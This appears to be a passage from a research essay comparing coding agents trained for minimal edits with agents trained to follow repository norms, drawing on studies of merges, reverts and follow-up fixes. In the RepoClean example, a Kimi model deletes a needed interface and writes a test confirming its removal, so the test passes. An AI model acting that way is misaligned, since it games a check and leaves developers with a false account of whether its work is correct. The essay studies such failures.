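An agent that follows norms can invent a rule from a coincidence in the code, follow a rule the project has dropped, or apply a real rule where it doesn't hold. It may then do work that nobody wanted. He and colleagues found 86% of RepoNorm's norms to be accurate, so about one in seven was wrong in some detail. If an agent acted on five such norms and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 53% (1 − 0.86⁵). Some of these errors would do no harm, but a project reuses the same set of norms for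 many tasks, so one wrong norm can cause the same mistake in many patches. He and colleagues also warn that RepoNorm doesn't yet update a set of norms efficiently when the repository changes.

Both kinds of mistake can occur when agents remove obsolete code from a repository, which *RepoClean* (2026) tests. In a task from Jedi, a Python code-analysis library, a DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and added a second method for restoring it. In a task from explainshell, a tool that explains shell commands, a Kimi model deleted an interface that the program still needed. It then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone, and the test passed. A developer who relied on the agent's tests would have learned of the mistake only when something else broke.

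### What reviewers refuse before merging

METR's study comes closest to measuring how often maintainers would refuse patches that pass the tests. The maintainers reviewed the agents' patches without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

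The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. The code-quality category combines refusals for verbose code, which would favor training for small edits, with refusals for code that doesn't meet the project's standards, which would favor training for norms. The number of refusals in this category therefore doesn't show which approach is better.

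METR's procedure also excluded some of the evidence for each approach. METR told maintainers to ignore testing requirements, so agents weren't penalized for omitting tests, and it deleted leftover debugging files before the review, so agents weren't penalized for adding them. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and maintainers may have different complaints about later models.

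Rejections of real pull requests are harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 353 rejected pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. The agent had clearly failed in only 35.7% of them. As in the other studies of rejections, many (31.2%) were rejected for workflow reasons, and the researchers could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%.

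The merged pull requests in the same study are better evidence about omissions. The researchers read 364 of them and found that 15.4% needed help from a reviewer, who either gave feedback that the agent acted on or added commits. The help commonly concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's conventions, rather than the main function of the code. This supports teaching agents each repository's norms, but the study did not measure how long the help took. If each case took ten minutes, reviewers would spend an average of about a minute and a half per merged pull request. If each took an hour, the average would be about nine minutes.

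Agents also differed widely in how often they needed help. Reviewers stepped in on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. Peralta and colleagues think this partly reflects the projects, since some have stricter checks and expect several rounds of revision. An agent might therefore seem to cause few surprises because it works mostly in projects with less careful review.

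Reviewers rarely give size as their reason for rejecting a pull request. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that it accounted for 1.5% of agents' rejected pull requests and none of those written by people. Size probably matters more than those figures suggest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that the largest group of rejected pull requests had no meaningful human review, and reviewers may have ignored some of them because they were too long to read.

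A small patch may be easier to merge without being any safer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, found that projects accepted small fixes that removed code more often than fixes that added large mechanisms. The study did not test whether changing a fix's size would change its chances of being accepted. Acceptance was also weak evidence that a fix worked. Of 30 merged fixes the researchers measured, nine gave no significant gain in speed or made the program slower. Among 28 that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the original, slow code, so those tests could not detect a fix that failed to improve speed.

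### What turns up after merging

Studies of merged code compare agents with people, not agents trained for small edits with agents trained to follow norms. They give some idea of how common surprises are and what kinds occur, but they can't show which training would have prevented them.

Few merged patches need a repair soon afterward. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem an earlier one had introduced. In a period with data on both groups, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's had such a fix within 30 days, or about one extra fix per 75 merges for agents. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came in the first week.

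This method misses many omissions. A later pull request counted as a fix only if it edited a file that the original had also edited, and overlap in files such as changelogs didn't qualify. If an agent forgot Jinja's changelog entry and a maintainer added it the next day, the study would record no fix. It would also miss a repair to a caller in a file that the agent should have edited but didn't. The actual number of surprises could be much higher, particularly for agents that make small edits.

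Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the pull requests fixing an agent's patch came from the same agent. Such repairs may take little of a developer's time once someone has noticed the problem. There were few warning signs at merge time, but within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix. That comparison held the number of files constant, so it reflects how many rounds of work a patch took more than how many files it changed.

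Reverts are a more direct sign of regret, because someone decided that the project was better off without the change. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the 90 days after each merge and found reverts for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot did not differ significantly from people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted those of OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often.

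The study doesn't show that Codex's training prevents surprises. Developers choose which agent gets which task, and Kraishan warns that some may give their agents safer work. The study identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, but in a busy file, those commits may have undone somebody else's work. Reverts are also a poor measure of omissions, because people usually repair an omission by adding the missing code.

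Measures that adjust for patch size can make large patches appear to need little follow-up. Kraishan divided the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file by the number of lines in the pull request. By this measure, Claude Code's patches needed the least follow-up, but its median pull request was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for people. If each of these median pull requests had two later commits, Claude Code would score 0.4 per 100 lines and the person would score 3.8. Adding 50 lines of needless checks to either pull request would improve its score.

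Functions and classes added by agents are removed more often and sooner than those added by people, which could mean that agents add code nobody needs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that 7.33% of the functions and classes added by agents were later removed, compared with 4.10% of those added by people. The median time to removal was three days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. The median pull request had about the same number of changed lines in both groups (90 and 88), so longer patches don't explain the difference. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents do more work on tests and documentation, which change quickly. Some of the removals may also have been planned steps in a larger piece of work.

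Tracking code for longer hasn't settled whether agents' code needs more repair than people's. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 repositories over 13 months. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines about as often as people's, but the rate of changes or deletions made to fix problems was 46% higher for agents' lines. Projects that merged more pull requests without review also had a greater maintenance burden from agents' code. This could be because review catches surprises, or because projects with little review have other weaknesses.

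Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reran five published designs on one dataset and found that a single change of method could alter each result. For Xia and Miller's finding about fixes, that change was to the method of classifying later commits by purpose.

The results also depend on whether researchers treat each line as separate evidence. A commit that deletes 500 lines may reflect a single decision, but treating the lines as independent counts it as 500. When Rahman and colleagues did this, 15 of 22 analyses showed that Devin's code was modified sooner than people's. When they allowed for similarities among lines in the same repository, only three did, no more than expected by chance. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to go unchanged longer than people's code.

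The most serious surprises in a library include changes that break other people's programs. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) checked Python pull requests for changes that could do this, such as removing a public function or altering its parameters. They found at least one in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.2% of people's. But agents' file changes contained one more often than people's in refactoring (6.72% versus 4.36%) and routine upkeep (9.35% versus 4.95%). The researchers call these potential breaking changes because they couldn't tell whether any other program used the affected code.

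These results support conservative edits more than short ones. Renaming one parameter of a public function may take only a few tokens, but it breaks every program that passes the argument by name. The size penalty for this change would be tiny, while a project's compatibility rule could forbid it.

Small differences in behavior can also make later work harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), agents worked on a follow-up task, starting from either an agent's or a person's solution to an earlier task. Across four benchmarks and four models, building on agents' code led to fewer solved follow-up tasks more often than building on people's code did. Standard measures of code quality didn't explain this well, and the clearest sign in the code was a subtle drift in behavior. This supports leaving existing behavior alone. However, the researchers excluded cases where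 the first agent had already solved the follow-up task, which left out some cases where extra work paid off.

### A simple cost comparison

The frequency of each error matters less than its frequency multiplied by its cost. For an average patch, the expected cost of surprises, including the cost of trying to avoid them, is

cost = x·Cₓ + o·Cₒ + m·Cₘ + r.

Here *x* is the chance of an unneeded change, *o* the chance of an omission, and *m* the chance that the agent misreads a norm. Each *C* is the average cost of finding and fixing the corresponding error, and *r* is the cost of reading the norms, including extra tokens and waiting time.

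The table compares a throwaway script, which one person will run once, with a library that thousands of programs use. All the numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Effort is measured in minutes of a developer's time.

| Item | Chance, small edits | Chance, norms | Cost in script | Cost in library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unneeded change | 5% | 15% | 5 | 20 |
| Omission | 40% | 15% | 2 | 60 |
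| Misread norm | 0% | 5% | 5 | 120 |
| Reading the norms | 0% | 100% | 3 | 3 |

In the script, the agent that makes small edits takes 0.05 × 5 + 0.40 × 2, or about 1.1 minutes per patch. The agent that follows norms takes 4.3 minutes, including three for reading. Even if reading took no time, it would take 1.3 minutes, still more than the small-edit agent, because the script's owner hardly cares about a missing test or changelog entry.

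In the library, an omission costs an hour instead of two minutes, and the ranking flips. Small edits cost 25 minutes per patch and following norms costs 21. In general, following norms is cheaper if what it saves on omissions exceeds what it adds in other costs:

(difference in *o*) × Cₒ > (difference in *x*) × Cₓ + m·Cₘ + r.

With the library's figures, the left side is 0.25 × 60 = 15 minutes and the right side is 2 + 6 + 3 = 11. Small edits would come out ahead again if an omission took up less than 44 minutes, or if the agent misread a norm in more than 8.3% of patches instead of 5%. The case for norms in an important library therefore depends on how accurately the agent reads them. A project where a misapplied norm would do serious damage might do better with small edits, even if it has many rules.

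An agent that combined both habits without weakening either would have a 5% chance of making an unneeded change, a 15% chance of omitting something and a 5% chance of misreading a norm. In the library, it would take up 19 minutes per patch, less than either of the other agents. In the script, it would take up 3.8 minutes, more than the agent that only makes small edits, unless it recognized that the script had no norms worth looking for.

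The assumption that following norms leads to more unneeded changes may be wrong. Li and colleagues gave an agent a document of project lessons, and it wrote shorter patches. If the chance of an unneeded change were 5% for both agents, the advantage of norms in the library would grow from four minutes to six. The advantage also depends on how often the norms are reused. RepoNorm takes about nine minutes to generate a set of norms, which adds almost nothing per patch in a library with hundreds of tasks, but in a script with only one task it would take longer than dealing with all the surprises it could prevent.

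An average can hide the worst surprises. If 40 omissions took an average of 60 minutes to repair, each might have taken an hour, or 39 might have taken ten minutes each and the other 33.5 hours. A forgotten changelog entry and a forgotten recovery step are both omissions, but only the recovery step could cause a failure for users. Someone responsible for a payment system might reasonably accept a higher average repair time to avoid the worst cases, and so prefer whichever approach made those rarer. The studies of reverts and follow-up fixes count events but don't measure how long each one took to repair, so they don't provide the *C* values for this calculation.

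### A trial that would decide it

No published study appears to have trained the same model both ways and compared the results. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a pilot that compares an agent given only a maintenance request with the same agent given the request plus a written boundary for the task. The pilot tests run-time instructions rather than training, and the paper makes no claim about other repositories or agents.

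A trial could start with one open-weight model and train four copies of it by reinforcement learning, using the same tasks, tools and amount of computing:

| Agent | Reward for passing tests | Penalty for unneeded code | Reward for following norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Small edits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Norms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four agents would have access to the contribution guides, settings and history of every repository, but no one would tell them which norms applied. Otherwise, a good result for norms might come from better information rather than training. The norm reward would also have to penalize applying a rule where it doesn't hold. The researchers would need to tune the size penalty and the norm reward with equal care on separate repositories, since a badly chosen weight could make either approach look worse than it is.

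The test repositories should be new to the model and range from scripts to widely used libraries. Some should have opposite rules on the same subject. The tasks should include one-line fixes, new features, renames and bugs whose cause is outside the failing function. A trial with only small bugs would favor training for small edits, and one with only new features in projects with long contribution guides would favor training for norms.

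Maintainers would review the patches without knowing which agent had written them. For each problem, they would record whether the patch had an unneeded change, lacked a required one, misapplied a norm or failed to solve the task, and they would mark verbosity and broken standards separately. They would also record how long each problem took to find and repair. As an additional check, the researchers could compare each patch with the developers' version and measure missing and extra code separately, as *SWE-Serve* (2026) does. *SWE-Serve* treats these figures only as rough indicators, because another correct solution may have a different scope.

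To catch surprises that review alone would miss, the researchers could run hidden tests of existing behavior, then have developers or another agent build further features on the accepted patches. They would mainly report the total minutes per task, from first review to last repair, along with the times for the slowest few percent of tasks.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in costly surprises from 10% of patches to 7%, such a trial would need roughly 1,350 patches per agent if the patches were independent. Reviewing all 5,400 patches from the four agents at 15 minutes each would take 1,350 hours. Giving the agents the same tasks would reduce the number of patches needed, but patches from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, which would increase the number. Testing a few tasks in each of many repositories would therefore be better than testing hundreds in each of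 a few.

If the agent trained on norms caused the fewest costly surprises in libraries and the most in scripts, developers would have good reason to choose an agent by project. If the agent trained on both approaches caused fewer than the agents trained on only one, whatever the project, developers would have little reason to choose between them. A second round could give all four agents the same verified list of norms for each repository, to show whether the training had taught anything that a good instruction file couldn't supply. If the agent trained for small edits then did as well as the one trained on norms, it would be cheaper to train agents for small edits and have each project write down its rules.
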